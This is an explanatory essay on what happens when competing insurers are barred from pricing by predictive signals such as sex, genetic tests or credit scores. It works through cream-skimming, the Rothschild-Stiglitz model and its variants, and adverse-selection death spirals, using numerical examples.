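# What happens when competing firms are barred from using predictive information

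## What does it mean to bar competitors from using predictive information?

A use ban forbids every firm in a market from letting a particular fact about a customer affect the price, the terms or the decision to accept that customer. Such a fact is a signal, meaning anything observable that helps predict a customer's cost or behavior. Sex predicts car accidents and length of life, a genetic test can predict illness, and a credit record predicts loan defaults and, less obviously, car insurance claims. The European Union has forbidden insurers to price by sex since December 2012. Several countries have imposed temporary or renewable moratoriums on insurers' use of genetic tests. In the United States, the Affordable Care Act of 2010 lets health insurers vary prices only by age, family status, area and tobacco use, and restricts even those (Dionne and Rothschild, 2014, *Economic Effects of Risk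 Classification Bans*).

Most such rules are meant to address a concern about fairness, since people do not choose their sex or their genes. Economists add a second reason, reclassification risk, which is the risk of being moved to a higher-priced group when new information about oneself appears. Dionne and Rothschild imagine people who know nothing about their own risk and all pay the average price for full insurance. A test then becomes available that would show each of them whether they are high or low risk. If insurers set prices by the result, a cautious person is better off refusing the test, leaving aside any use it has for treatment, because it would add nothing to her cover and would make her premium uncertain. A ban on using the result removes that uncertainty. The ban's drawbacks depend on how firms and customers respond to it, which depends in turn on why firms use signals.

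### Why a competitive firm uses any signal that predicts cost

Take 1,000 drivers, each of whom may suffer a loss of $10,000 in the coming year. For 750 of them the chance is 2%, so the expected cost of insuring one is $200. For the other 250 the chance is 6% and the expected cost $600. An insurer that cannot tell them apart breaks even, ignoring overheads, at the average cost:

(750 × $200 + 250 × $600) / 1,000 = $300

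Suppose every insurer charges $300, and one of them finds a signal that separates the two groups. It offers $280 to the low-risk drivers only. Each of them saves $20 by switching, and the insurer earns $80 on each. Its rivals are left with 250 high-risk drivers who each pay $300 and cost $600, so the rivals lose $75,000 in total. They can raise their price to $600, or get the signal and bid for the low-risk drivers too. Once several firms have the signal, competition pushes the low-risk price down towards $200, while high-risk drivers pay $600. Risk classification means sorting customers by signals and charging each group according to its expected cost, and one firm willing to undercut its rivals is enough to start it.

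Dionne and Rothschild derive the same result formally. In their model, a single price lasts only if the law imposes it or if some other intervention removes the gain from cream-skimming, which means picking off the low-risk customers. One such intervention is payments between insurers to even out their customers' risks.

American health insurance went through something like this sequence in the mid-twentieth century. The nonprofit Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans used community rating, which means charging everybody one price or varying prices only within set limits. Commercial insurers entered in the 1940s, based prices on customers' own medical claims, and offered the healthiest customers lower prices than the nonprofits did. Commercial insurers held 45% of the market by 1950, and by 1959 fewer than a third of the Blue plans still relied on community rating alone. In *Did Blue Cross and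 Blue Shield Suffer from Adverse Selection*, Thomasson (2002) used a survey of almost 3,000 families to check whether the Blues had ended up with costlier customers. She found little or no sign of this among people insured through a group, where average medical spending in 1957 was $496 per family with the Blues and $459 with commercial insurers. She concluded that the Blues did end up with costlier customers among people who bought insurance individually.

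Neither finding isolates the effect of the pricing rule. The Blues had already begun to price some groups based on each group's own claims, as a firm under competitive pressure should, so the near-equality in the group market may be a result of that change. In the individual market, commercial insurers often required a physical examination where the Blues asked only for a health statement, so the Blues' looser screening could have produced much of the difference even without the pricing rule.

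Car insurance is a later and faster case. The FTC (2007), the US competition and consumer-protection agency, described how the insurer Progressive moved into the lower-risk part of the market in the early 1990s. Progressive looked for drivers whom other companies were overcharging relative to their risk and offered them the same cover for less. Many incumbents responded by adopting scores built from credit records. By the time of the report, the fifteen largest car insurers, which had 72% of the market in 2005, all used such scores. The FTC thought the incumbents had reason to adopt the scores anyway and that Progressive mostly led them to do so sooner.

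Cather (2018), in *Cream Skimming*, studied the same episode and the later spread of telematics (devices that record how a person actually drives). He found that rivals copy a successful signal quickly because insurers that are slow to do so accumulate high-risk customers. Copying is also cheap when a vendor sells the signal, and one score vendor told the FTC that it supplied roughly 350 insurers. Blier-Wong (2026), in *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling*, suggests that foundation models, AI models trained on broad data and reused for many tasks, could also help an insurer draw low-risk customers away from its rivals. An insurer with no image model of its own could use a foundation model to spot worn roofs and offer owners of sound roofs a lower price. Its competitors would keep the worn roofs at a premium calculated for a mix of worn and sound ones.

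The same example shows why a firm seldom gives up a signal alone. If one insurer returns to charging everyone $300 while its rivals charge low-risk drivers $200 and high-risk drivers $600, it will attract only the 250 high-risk drivers.

Root, an American car insurer that prices mainly on driving behaviour, pledged to stop using credit scores in *We're dropping credit score from car insurance pricing by 2025. Here's why* (2020), and added that "we can't do it alone". Root (2021) then wrote to Washington State's insurance regulator in support of banning all insurers from using credit history, and reported that it had sped up its entry into the state because of the rule. Coverager's trade report *Root's broken promise* found that the company was still using credit scores in a Nevada filing and planned to use credit history in North Carolina. This fits the theory but does not prove it. Root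 also needed regulators' approval for any new pricing model, and a company whose strength is driving data has a commercial interest in its rivals losing credit data.

### What a rule can forbid

A rule can bar a firm from collecting predictive information, asking the customer for it, using it to set the price, or using it to turn the customer away. These rules differ more than they seem to. For example, if a firm is only barred from asking, customers with good test results may still volunteer them, and the firm may infer that those who stay silent have worse results.

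A ban that covers only prices still lets firms use predictive information to decide whom to serve. An insurer that must charge every driver $300, for example, loses $300 on each high-risk customer and gains by refusing them. Lawmakers therefore typically pair community rating with a duty to accept all applicants. That duty wouldn't be enough on its own either, because an insurer that can charge anything can quote a price that no one will pay.

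The FTC explained that insurers separate underwriting, which assigns an applicant to a risk pool with a base price, from rating, which adjusts that price up or down. American rules on credit scores restrict these steps in different ways. Alabama lets insurers use the scores but forbids them to refuse cover or renewal because of the scores alone, according to NAIC's *Use of Credit Reports/Scoring in Underwriting* (2025), a survey of state rules by the association of US insurance regulators. Until May 2024, Nevada had a temporary rule against using the scores to raise premiums, which the Consumer Federation of America (2023) defended in court.

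A ban on collecting a piece of information, such as customers' sex, looks like the strictest kind, but it also makes it hard for a firm to check whether its other data reveal that information. Blier-Wong points out that, for AI models, nobody can directly measure how accurately the inputs predict a protected attribute without observations of that attribute.

### Cost and willingness to pay

The signals discussed so far predict cost, but firms also want to predict how much a customer is willing to pay. Suppose two drivers each cost $200 to insure and one of them never compares quotes. An insurer might charge that driver $260. A rival could then profit by offering the same driver $250, and another by offering $240, so insurers can profit from the signal only where they have few rivals or customers don't compare prices. Dionne and Rothschild therefore leave such signals out of their competitive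 model and note that firms may use them where competition is weak. Barring a signal that predicts only willingness to pay also gives low-risk customers no reason to leave the market, since the two drivers cost the same to insure. Some bans are hard to judge because the same fact can predict both cost and willingness to pay.

### Who knows the signal

Customers know their sex, and people who have taken a genetic test usually know the result. When the law forbids firms to use such a fact, customers can still act on it. The common price is a bargain for those who expect high costs, so they buy more, while those who expect low costs buy less or nothing. This is called adverse selection. Cather and others also use the term for an insurer losing its good customers to a better-informed rival. A ban that binds all firms removes that second problem, because no firm can use information that its rivals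 lack, but it can create the first by leaving customers free to use information that firms cannot.

Now suppose the signal is a score that only the firm can compute, using thousands of data points and a model the customer never sees. If all 1,000 drivers believe they face the average 3% chance of a loss, a price of $300 looks the same to each of them, and low-risk drivers have no more reason to leave than anyone else. Barring every insurer from using the score should then produce far less adverse selection. Most of the theory of use bans assumes instead that customers fully know their own risk.

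A smaller literature covers the reverse case. Villeneuve (2000) studied a monopoly insurer that judges risk better than its customers do, and found that low-risk people end up better covered than high-risk people, the opposite of what the standard theory predicts. Brunnermeier, Lamba and Segura-Rodriguez (2026), in *Inverse selection*, argue that big data and AI are making this reversal common. In their model, the customer knows one fact about herself, but only the insurer knows how that fact correlates with another that matters for risk. In many real cases, each side probably knows something the other doesn't. A homeowner knows that her roof is old but not how that affects expected claims, though she may learn this from the first quote she receives.

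Customers may also fail to use what they know, which *Risk Classification and Health Insurance* (Dionne and Rothschild, 2012) gives as one explanation for the mixed evidence on adverse selection. Some research has found demand for life insurance insensitive to both price and risk. In *Some Novel Perspectives on Risk Classification*, Thomas says adverse selection is often hard to observe in practice. He also objects to the term, because some adverse selection may be good for the public.

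### What can happen after a ban

The 1,000 drivers in the earlier example all know their own risk group. If a law forbids insurers from using the signal and every driver buys at $300, the result is pooling, in which people with different risks buy the same contract at the same price. Low-risk drivers then cross-subsidize high-risk drivers. Each low-risk driver pays $100 more than their expected cost, and the resulting $75,000 covers the shortfall from the 250 high-risk drivers, who each pay $300 less than theirs. This pooling is stable if the law makes insurance compulsory, or if low-risk drivers dislike risk enough to accept the price.

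Suppose, though, that 250 of the low-risk drivers will pay no more than $290. They go without insurance, and the average cost of covering those who remain rises to $333, as does the price. If the other 500 low-risk drivers will pay up to $350, they stay and the price settles there. If they will pay only $320, they leave as well. The price then rises to $600, which is what high-risk drivers would have paid with no ban, and 750 people have lost their cover without benefit to anyone. Economists call this cycle unravelling, or a death spiral.

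Customers may also stay insured but buy less coverage. An insurer can sell a full policy alongside a cheap one with a high deductible, the part of a loss that the customer bears, and let low-risk customers pick the cheap one. Dionne and Rothschild give a more direct example from health insurance, where insurers barred from pricing by sex can offer one policy that covers everything and a cheaper one that leaves out childbirth and gynaecological care. The ban then changes almost nothing, because men and women sort themselves into different policies.

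The firm may instead use a proxy, a permitted variable that has some of the banned one's predictive power. Suppose 600 of the 750 low-risk drivers own small cars, but only 50 of the 250 high-risk drivers do. An insurer that prices by car size breaks even at $231 for small cars and $429 for large ones. The $198 difference is about half the original $400 gap. But the 150 low-risk drivers with large cars are now charged $129 more than under plain pooling.

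The outcomes can also occur together. With the limits given earlier ($290 for some low-risk drivers, $350 for the rest), none of those 150 drivers will pay $429, so they drop out or take a thinner policy. If they all drop out, the price for large cars rises to $600, while the pool of small-car owners, with 600 low risks and 50 high ones, remains stable at $231.

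## What does the Rothschild-Stiglitz model predict when a signal is banned?

Low-risk customers who dislike a pooled price can leave the market or stay and buy less cover. *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) sets out the standard model of the second response. In its basic form, a ban meant to help high-risk customers leaves them no better or worse off and makes low-risk customers worse off. This result depends on several assumptions, and under some alternatives high-risk customers can gain.

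### The set-up

Everybody starts with the same wealth and faces the same possible loss. People differ only in how likely the loss is, so there are low risks and high risks. An insurance contract has two parts: a premium, which the customer pays whatever happens, and an indemnity, which the insurer pays if the loss occurs. A person whose chance of a loss is p values a contract at

(1 − p) × U(wealth − premium) + p × U(wealth − loss − premium + indemnity)

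where U, or utility, measures how much the person values a given amount of money. Utility rises with money, but more and more slowly, which makes people risk-averse: they prefer a certain amount to a gamble with the same average.

Insurers care only about expected profit, and new ones can enter freely. Customers know their own chance of a loss. Insurers either cannot see it or, under a ban, may not act on it, so they must sell each contract to anyone who asks. Each customer can hold only one contract, an assumption called exclusivity, which lets an insurer fix the amount of cover as well as the price.

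A set of contracts is an equilibrium if none of them loses money and no insurer could add another contract that at least breaks even. Each insurer takes its rivals' contracts as given when it considers adding one.

Suppose each person has wealth of 100, faces a possible loss of 64, and has utility equal to the square root of money. The chance of a loss is 10% for low risks and 40% for high risks. Without insurance, a low-risk person has expected utility of 0.9 × √100 + 0.1 × √36 = 9.6, the same as from a certain 92.16. This amount is her certainty equivalent, and changes in it measure her gains and losses in money. She would pay up to 7.84 for full cover, which costs an insurer 6.40 on average. A high-risk person would pay up to 29.44 for full cover, which costs 25.60 on average.

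If insurers may use a signal that reveals each person's risk, competition pushes the price for each risk group down to the cost of covering it. Everyone buys full cover, with low-risk people paying 6.40 and high-risk people paying 25.60.

### Why a common contract does not last

Suppose a law bans the signal and 5% of customers are high risks. The average chance of a loss is then 11.5%, so an insurer that sells full cover to everybody breaks even at a premium of 7.36. Low risks would rather pay this than go uninsured, so the ban seems to produce pooling.

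A rival can draw low-risk customers out of the pool without using any signal, by offering cover of 54 for a premium of 5.80. The customer then bears 10 of the loss. Giving up this cover costs a low-risk customer 1 on average and a high-risk customer 4, while the premium falls by 1.56. Low-risk customers therefore switch, even allowing for their dislike of risk, while high-risk customers stay. The rival earns an average of 0.40 on each low-risk customer. The original insurer is left with only high-risk customers, who each pay 7.36 and cost 25.60 on average.

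A rival can draw low risks away from any pooled contract that breaks even, whatever its level of cover. Low risks will always give up a little cover for a smaller cut in the premium than high risks would need, so the rival can attract only low risks by offering slightly less cover at a slightly lower premium. It collects almost the same premium per unit of cover as the pooled contract, but its claims fall from the average rate to the low-risk rate, so it makes a profit. Rothschild and Stiglitz conclude that no pooling equilibrium can exist in their model.

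### What each group buys instead

If there is an equilibrium, the two groups must buy different contracts, and each contract must break even on its own. With or without the ban, high risks get full cover at 25.60, which is the best contract for them that breaks even.

Low risks cannot have full cover at 6.40, because high risks would buy it too. Insurers have to cut the low-risk contract back until high risks no longer want it. If it covers an amount q at the low-risk rate of 0.1 per unit, high risks are indifferent when

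0.6 × √(100 − 0.1q) + 0.4 × √(36 + 0.9q) = √74.4

The right-hand side is a high-risk person's utility with full cover at 25.60. The solution is q ≈ 8.85, for a premium of about 0.88. Low-risk people get cover for about 14% of the loss. These are separating contracts, designed so that people of each risk type choose a different contract and so reveal their type.

The ban lowers the low-risk person's certainty equivalent from 93.60 to 92.60. With no insurance at all it would be 92.16, so she loses about 70% of what insurance was worth to her. High risks gain nothing from the ban. Rothschild and Stiglitz call the harm that high risks do to low risks in such a market "completely dissipative", meaning that nobody receives what the low risks lose.

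The harm to each low-risk person does not depend on how many high-risk people there are. Dionne, Fombaron and Mimra (2023), in *Adverse Selection in Insurance*, point out that both contracts depend only on the two loss probabilities and customers' attitudes to risk. Low-risk people would get the same meagre cover in a market with 15% high-risk people as in one with 60%.

In practice, a contract like the low-risk one might be a policy with a very high deductible. But the existence of such policies is weak evidence for the model. Dionne and colleagues note that insurers' transaction costs or moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care, could also explain them.

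### When high risks are few

The separating contracts are only a candidate for equilibrium. They too can fail, this time because a pooled contract undercuts them.

If 5% of customers are high risks, the pooled contract that low risks like best provides cover of about 38.3 for a premium of 4.40. It gives them a certainty equivalent of 92.84, against 92.60 from the separating contract. High risks prefer it too, since they get much of their cover far below cost. The separating pair is therefore unstable, because an insurer could offer the pooled cover for slightly more than 4.40, attract everybody and make a profit. But another insurer could then draw the low risks away from the pool, as before, so no set of contracts is stable.

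In the example, this happens whenever high risks make up less than about 7.4% of customers. That figure assumes each insurer sells a single contract. If an insurer can sell several contracts and use the profit on one to cover a loss on another, it can break the separating pair more easily, and the threshold rises to about 10.4%.

According to Rothschild and Stiglitz, there is no equilibrium when low-risk people would lose less by pooling with high-risk people than by separating from them. They lose little by pooling if there are few high-risk people to subsidise or if the two groups' risks are similar. They lose a lot by separating if they strongly dislike being left with partial cover. In a more realistic population, where risk varies continuously from person to person, the model never has an equilibrium, because some people always have nearly the same risk and would gain by pooling.

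When the model has no equilibrium, it makes no prediction. This does not mean the market will collapse, and real insurers do go on selling policies. The cases without an equilibrium include some that matter most to lawmakers, such as a genetic mutation that is rare but greatly raises the risk of illness.

### Three ways to restore a prediction

Economists have tried to fill the gap with three alternatives, each named after the economists who proposed it. All three drop the original model's assumption that insurers expect their rivals not to react to a new contract.

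In Riley's version, an insurer expects rivals to respond to a new contract by adding their own. An insurer that introduced the pooled contract (38.3 of cover for 4.40) would expect a rival to draw away its low risks by offering, say, 33 of cover for 3.70. So no insurer introduces the pooled contract, and the separating contracts survive whatever the share of high risks.

In Wilson's version, insurers expect rivals to withdraw contracts that start losing money. Suppose an insurer considers drawing low-risk customers away from the pooled contract with the same offer of 33 of cover for 3.70. The pooled contract would lose money, its sellers would withdraw it, and its high-risk customers would move to the new contract. Covering everybody for 33 costs 3.80 per person, so the new contract would lose money too. Insurers foresee this, so none of them makes the offer and the pooled contract survives.

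The Miyazaki-Wilson-Spence version still assumes that insurers expect rivals to withdraw unprofitable contracts, but it also lets one contract on an insurer's menu subsidise another. Low risks can gain by subsidising high risks. Insurers limit low risks' cover only to stop high risks from choosing the same contract, and high risks are less tempted by that contract when full cover is cheaper. If 5% of customers are high risk, 19 low-risk customers share the cost of subsidising each high-risk customer. Under the best menu for low risks, each pays about 0.50 more than their expected cost, which lowers the price of full cover from 25.60 to 16.18. In return, they get 35.1 of cover, compared with 8.85 under separating contracts without a subsidy.

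The table compares the outcomes in the example when 5% of customers are high risks.

| | Low risks buy | High risks buy | Certainty equivalent, low / high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal allowed | 64 of cover for 6.40 | 64 for 25.60 | 93.60 / 74.40 |
| Ban, Riley | 8.85 for 0.88 | 64 for 25.60 | 92.60 / 74.40 |
| Ban, Wilson | 38.3 for 4.40 | 38.3 for 4.40 | 92.84 / 84.83 |
| Ban, Miyazaki-Wilson-Spence | 35.1 for 4.01 | 64 for 16.18 | 92.87 / 83.82 |

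Low risks lose from the ban in every version. High risks gain nothing under Riley's assumption and a great deal under the other two. Under Miyazaki-Wilson-Spence, the losses still exceed the gains. Among 100 customers, the 95 low risks lose about 69 in total and the 5 high risks gain about 47. The subsidy disappears once high risks reach 10.4% of customers, because it would then cost low risks more than the extra cover is worth to them. The menu reverts to the original separating contracts, and high risks gain nothing.

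So the predicted effect of a ban depends on how insurers expect their rivals to react. Dionne and colleagues report that theorists still have not agreed on a model of equilibrium in these markets, and that results are sensitive to small details of how insurers compete. For example, Miyazaki-Wilson-Spence contracts emerge if insurers can leave the market at a small cost after seeing each other's offers. They can also emerge if policyholders share in the insurer's profits, as in many mutual companies, because a contract designed to draw away low-risk customers then becomes less attractive. But if each insurer has too little capital to serve the whole market, the original separating contracts can survive.

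Rothschild and Stiglitz doubted Wilson's version. They found it odd that insurers would respond to a newcomer by dropping policies but never by adding them, and they saw no reason for a single firm in a competitive market to consider how its offer would change other firms' offers. Kosenko, Stiglitz and Yun (2022), in *Bilateral Information Disclosure in Adverse Selection Markets with Nonexclusive Competition*, repeat the objection, noting that under Wilson's assumption even a very small entrant causes every insurer to withdraw its pooled contract. This criticism seems fair for a market with hundreds of insurers, but it has less force where a few large companies watch each other's prices.

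*Redistribution by insurance market regulation* (Finkelstein, Poterba and Rothschild, 2009) supports a middle position. It fitted a model of this type to the United Kingdom's compulsory market for annuities, which pay the buyer an income for life. Women live longer on average, so their annuities cost more to provide, and a ban on pricing by sex shifts money from men to women. When insurers could redesign their menus of contracts in response, this shift was up to half smaller than under a scheme in which the contract was fixed. However, this result comes from a simulation of a market that people could not leave.

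### When the signal is imperfect

The signal in the example reveals each person's risk completely, but sex reveals it only partly because there are high and low risks among both men and women. Insurers that price by sex still have to offer a menu of contracts within each group, since they can't tell which members are high risks. Crocker and Snow (1986) worked out the effect of a ban in this case, and Dionne and Rothschild restate the result using Miyazaki-Wilson-Spence contracts.

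The model's prediction depends on a cutoff, which is 10.4% in the example. Low risks find it worthwhile to subsidize high risks when the high-risk share is below it. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, one safer than the other.

If the share of high risks is at or above the cutoff even in the safer group (for instance, 15% there and 25% in the riskier group), neither group's menu includes a subsidy when insurers use the signal, and the common menu under a ban has none either. Contracts without a subsidy don't depend on the share of high risks, so all three menus are identical and the ban changes nothing.

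The ban destroys value only if the share of high risks is below the cutoff in the safer group but at or above it in the market as a whole. Suppose high risks make up 5% of the safer group, 25% of the riskier one and 15% of the market. When insurers may use the signal, the safer group gets the subsidised menu from the table: 35.1 of cover for its low risks, and full cover at 16.18 for its high risks. Under a ban, everyone gets the same menu, which contains no subsidy because the overall share is 15%. This harms both types in the safer group. Low risks' cover falls to 8.85, and high risks again pay 25.60. The riskier group gets the same contracts as before.

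A ban redistributes between groups only if the share of high risks in the whole market is below the cutoff. If high risks make up 2% of one group and 8% of the other, their overall share is 5%, and a ban gives everyone the subsidised menu in the table. Everyone in the riskier group gains and everyone in the safer group loses. In the riskier group, the price of full cover for high risks falls from 21.58 to 16.18, and cover for low risks rises from 19.9 to 35.1. In the safer group, the price for high risks rises from 10.44 to 16.18, and cover for low risks falls from 51.9 to 35.1.

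Crocker and Snow show that this redistribution is inefficient, in the sense that a different arrangement could make some people better off and nobody worse off. Suppose the riskier group keeps the money that the ban has moved to it, but insurers may use the signal again. Only 2 in 100 members of the safer group would take the full-cover policy, so the group's low risks could subsidize a more generous one at little expense and get more cover for themselves in return. Both types in the safer group would be better off than under the ban, and nobody in the riskier group would be worse off. A ban can be inefficient in this sense even when the winners gain more than the losers lose. Here, with 100 people in each group, the ban raises the riskier group's certainty equivalents by about 63 in total and lowers the safer group's by about 49. Casey Rothschild (2011), in *The Efficiency of Categorical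 Discrimination in Insurance Markets*, finds that bans remain inefficient even when insurers have to pay to obtain the signal.

Such an improvement needs some device that preserves the transfer, such as a tax or basic social insurance. If a government simply lifts the ban, the transfer ends too. This is why Hoy (1982), in *Categorizing Risks in the Insurance Industry*, reached a more cautious conclusion a few years before Crocker and Snow. He compared market outcomes directly, using Wilson-type equilibria, and found that letting insurers use an imperfect signal improves matters without making anyone worse off only if the initial equilibrium involves no subsidy. The two results are compatible, but Hoy's is more relevant to a lawmaker who cannot make the transfers.

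Which of Crocker and Snow's cases a real market falls into is hard to tell, because nobody directly observes the share of people who are high risks. The cutoff for that share depends on the size of the loss, the gap between the two risk levels and how averse people are to risk. Dionne and colleagues cite later work showing that, for common forms of utility, the cutoff rises with risk aversion. Bans are therefore more likely to redistribute where people are strongly averse to the risk being insured and few of them are high risks.

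### If customers can hold several policies

All these results depend heavily on exclusivity, the assumption that each customer buys from only one insurer. Rothschild and Stiglitz defended it by pointing to policies that pay only for losses not covered elsewhere, so that someone who insures the same car twice doesn't collect twice. Insurers have reason to insist on such terms, because a customer who would profit from an accident might let one happen. The defence is weaker for life insurance, where a person can buy policies from several companies and each pays its full amount.

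The separating contracts fail without exclusivity. A high-risk person can buy the low-risk contract, which provides 8.85 of cover for 0.88, and then buy the remaining 55.15 of cover from another insurer at the high-risk rate. This costs 22.95 in total, 2.65 less than full cover from a single insurer. Every high-risk customer would do this, so the low-risk contract would lose money.

Pooling does not automatically result. Kosenko and colleagues show that no competitive equilibrium exists if some insurers secretly sell extra cover and the rest either always or never share their sales records. They solve this by letting customers and insurers decide what to disclose. Customers tell each insurer which other companies they have bought from, and each insurer then passes what it knows to the companies the customer did not name.

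This rule preserves the pool in two ways. Insurers that sell at the pooled price can find out if someone is buying more than the permitted amount, so high risks can't buy too much cheap cover. A newcomer that tries to attract only low risks can't check whether its customers hold other policies, so high risks can buy its contract and secretly top it up elsewhere, which makes the contract unprofitable.

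Everybody then buys the pooled contract that low risks like best, and high risks add cover at their own rate until they are fully insured. With 5% high risks in the worked example, all customers buy 38.3 of cover for 4.40. High risks buy another 25.7 for 10.28, so they pay 14.68 in total for full cover, compared with 25.60 when insurers may use the signal. A ban helps high risks more here than under Miyazaki-Wilson-Spence. But the pooled contract provides less cover as high risks become more common, and it disappears when they reach about 19% of customers, because beyond that point low risks would rather have no insurance than buy any at the pooled price.

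Kosenko and colleagues offer this mainly as a contribution to pure theory. The result holds only if insurers share enough information to stop high-risk customers from buying too much at the pooled price, but not enough to let any insurer enforce exclusivity. Other models of non-exclusive insurance reach different outcomes. In one that Kosenko and colleagues review, only the highest-risk people buy any cover.

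If a government required all insurers to record every sale in a public register, and could enforce this, exclusivity would return and with it the original Rothschild-Stiglitz result. A rule about sharing sales records could therefore determine whether a ban on using different information helps the people it is meant to help.

### What customers know and what firms can sell

The model also assumes that people know their own risk. If they don't, as with a score that only insurers can compute, and are otherwise alike, pooling at 7.36 can last. But Rothschild and Stiglitz show that their results hold even when people's estimates are imprecise, as long as they are right on average. In their example, some customers occasionally drink too much and others hardly ever drink. None of them knows how much drinking affects their own driving, but each knows the average risk of their group. Even people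 who all believe they face the same risk may choose different amounts of cover, if those who are in fact safer also tend to worry less about risk. The safer customers then buy less cover, and an insurer that notices the pattern can design a contract for them.

Customers may also learn about their own risk when insurers use a signal. Crocker, Rothschild and Snow (2025), in *The Theory of Risk Classification*, conclude that the case for allowing risk classification depends partly on whether applicants learn their risk from it. If a ban prevents quotes that would reveal applicants' risk, they remain uninformed and pooling works, unless they can find out in some other way.

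Finally, the model assumes that insurers can vary how much cover they sell, which lets them offer low risks limited cover at a low price. If law or custom fixes the amount of cover, low risks must either pay the pooled price for standard cover or go without. In the example, they would buy standard cover as long as high risks made up less than 7.5% of customers, and go without above that share.

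## When does a market collapse after a ban?

When every insurer sells the same standard cover after a ban, low-risk customers who dislike the pooled price can only leave. George Akerlof described a similar withdrawal in his 1970 paper on used cars. Buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, so they offer an average price, and owners of good cars refuse to sell at it.

### How the cycle runs

Dionne and Rothschild use a market like the following to show how a ban can destroy all trade. Everybody faces a possible loss of 1, and people's chances of suffering it are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Utility is again the square root of money. Insurers sell only full cover, and nobody has to buy it.

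While insurers may use a signal that reveals each person's chance, someone with a 30% chance pays 0.30, and everyone who faces any uncertainty buys. Once a law bans the signal, all customers face one price. A person whose chance of a loss is p buys at that price if

√(wealth − price) ≥ (1 − p) × √wealth + p × √(wealth − 1)

Suppose insurers start by charging 0.50, the average cost per person of covering the whole population. If everyone has wealth of 1, people with a chance below 29% find this too expensive and stay out. The remaining 71% cost 0.65 on average, so insurers lose money and raise the price to 0.65 the next year. More people leave, and the average cost rises again. The table shows this process for people with wealth of 1 and for people with wealth of 2, setting each year's price at the average cost of the previous year's buyers.

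| Year | Price, wealth 1 | Share who buy | Price, wealth 2 | Share who buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 71% | 0.50 | 54% |
| 2 | 0.65 | 59% | 0.73 | 31% |
| 3 | 0.70 | 55% | 0.85 | 18% |
| 4 | 0.73 | 52% | 0.91 | 11% |
| Eventually | 0.75 | 50% | 1.00 | none |

With wealth of 1, the market settles at a price of 0.75 and the riskier half of the population stays insured. With wealth of 2, no price below 1 breaks even, and nobody facing an uncertain loss buys insurance. The risks are the same in both cases, but a loss of 1 ruins someone with wealth of 1, so a person with a 50% chance of that loss would pay up to 0.75 for full cover. With wealth of 2, the same person would pay only 0.54.

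Einav and Finkelstein (2011), in *Selection in Insurance Markets*, note that many health insurers base their prices on the previous period's costs. Insurers that foresaw customers leaving would set the final price immediately, with the same outcome.

### Where the price settles

Einav and Finkelstein draw this market with three curves, ordering customers from the most to the least eager to buy. The demand curve shows each customer's willingness to pay, the marginal cost curve shows that customer's expected cost, and the average cost curve shows the average expected cost of that customer and everyone ahead in the order. Competition pushes the price to the point where demand meets average cost. In most markets, costs depend on technology and have little to do with who is buying, but here the most eager customers are also the most expensive, so average cost always lies above marginal cost.

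For example, a person with wealth of 1 and a 49% chance of a loss would pay up to 0.74 for insurance but cost the insurer only 0.49 on average. The insurer could profit by selling to that person alone. But it must offer everyone the same price, and the people who would accept a price of 0.74 cost 0.745 on average.

This market survives the ban, but few people benefit. People whose chance of a loss is above 75% pay less than their expected cost. The quarter of the population with the next-highest chances pay more than their expected cost, and the remaining half stop buying cover. When wealth is 2, nobody gains from the ban.

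In this example, total collapse does less harm than partial collapse. Measured in certainty equivalents, insurance at cost is worth 0.167 per person on average when wealth is 1, and the ban eliminates half of that value. When wealth is 2, insurance is worth only 0.029 per person, so losing all of it does about a third as much harm. The example is special, but Einav and Finkelstein make the general point that the harm need not rise with the number of people who lose cover.

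### What separates a smaller market from an empty one

Small differences in how much people value cover can greatly change how many stay insured. If wealth is 1.05 instead of 1, the share falls from 50% to 22%. It is 7% at 1.1 and zero from 1.125 upwards.

The spread of hidden risk also matters. If wealth stays at 2 but people's chances of loss range only from 46% to 54%, the average price is still 0.50, and even the safest person will pay it. If the chances range from 40% to 60%, the market settles at a price of 0.56, with 43% of people insured. The market collapses completely only when some people are almost certain to suffer the loss, because they have hardly any uncertainty left to insure and will pay almost nothing above their own cost.

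The last condition is that people are free not to buy insurance. A law requiring everyone to buy it would prevent the collapse by holding the price at 0.50 in either version of the original example. But many low-risk people would be worse off than with no insurance, because they would pay more than the cover is worth to them. This would be true of 46% of all people when wealth is 2 and 29% when it is 1.

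When a signal reveals risk only partly, a ban can even enlarge a market. Einav and Finkelstein give an example with three kinds of customer:

- 10% are men who cost 20 and would pay 30.
- 60% are women who cost 5 and would pay 20.
- 30% are men who cost 4 and would pay 7.5.

If insurers can't price by sex, they break even at a price of 6.2 and everybody buys. If they can, women pay 5, but covering all the men would take a price of 8, and the low-cost men go without insurance rather than pay that. The ban keeps these men insured by adding women, a large group of moderate risks, to their pool. However, Einav and Finkelstein find that when customers know nothing about their own risk beyond their sex, a ban can only do harm in this framework, because it creates adverse selection where none existed.

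### When no contract at all can be sold

A collapse of full cover might leave room for something less generous. Hendren (2013), in *Private Information and Insurance Rejections*, worked out when even that is impossible. Let A be the average chance of a loss among everyone whose chance is p or higher. No insurer can sell any contract, or any menu of contracts, without losing money if, for every p below 1,

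(value of extra money after the loss) / (value of extra money without it) ≤ [A / (1 − A)] × [(1 − p) / p]

The left-hand side measures how much people value moving a little money into the bad outcome. The right-hand side is the markup that a person with chance p of that outcome would face if the price of a little insurance had to cover the claims of everyone at least as risky. If nobody will pay that markup, every contract attracts customers who cost the insurer more than they pay.

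When chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, A is (1 + p)/2 and the right-hand side becomes (1 + p)/p, which falls towards 2 as p approaches 1, so people would have to accept a markup of at least 100%. With square-root utility and wealth of 2, the left-hand side is only 1.41, so insurers cannot keep the market open by offering deductibles or cheaper policies. The condition stops holding when wealth falls below 1.33. Between 1.125 and 1.33, full cover cannot be sold, but some partial contract could at least break even. In that range, the ban and a rule requiring every insurer to sell the same full policy would together close a market that either rule alone would leave open.

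The condition also explains why the market in the two-group example used for the Rothschild-Stiglitz model cannot collapse entirely, because the riskiest people have a 40% chance of a loss and an insurer can always sell them full cover at a price that reflects that risk. Strictly, trade disappears only if some people are arbitrarily close to certain to have a loss. Hendren shows that this requirement no longer applies if each contract has to attract some minimum share of customers, as it would if contracts were costly to set up.

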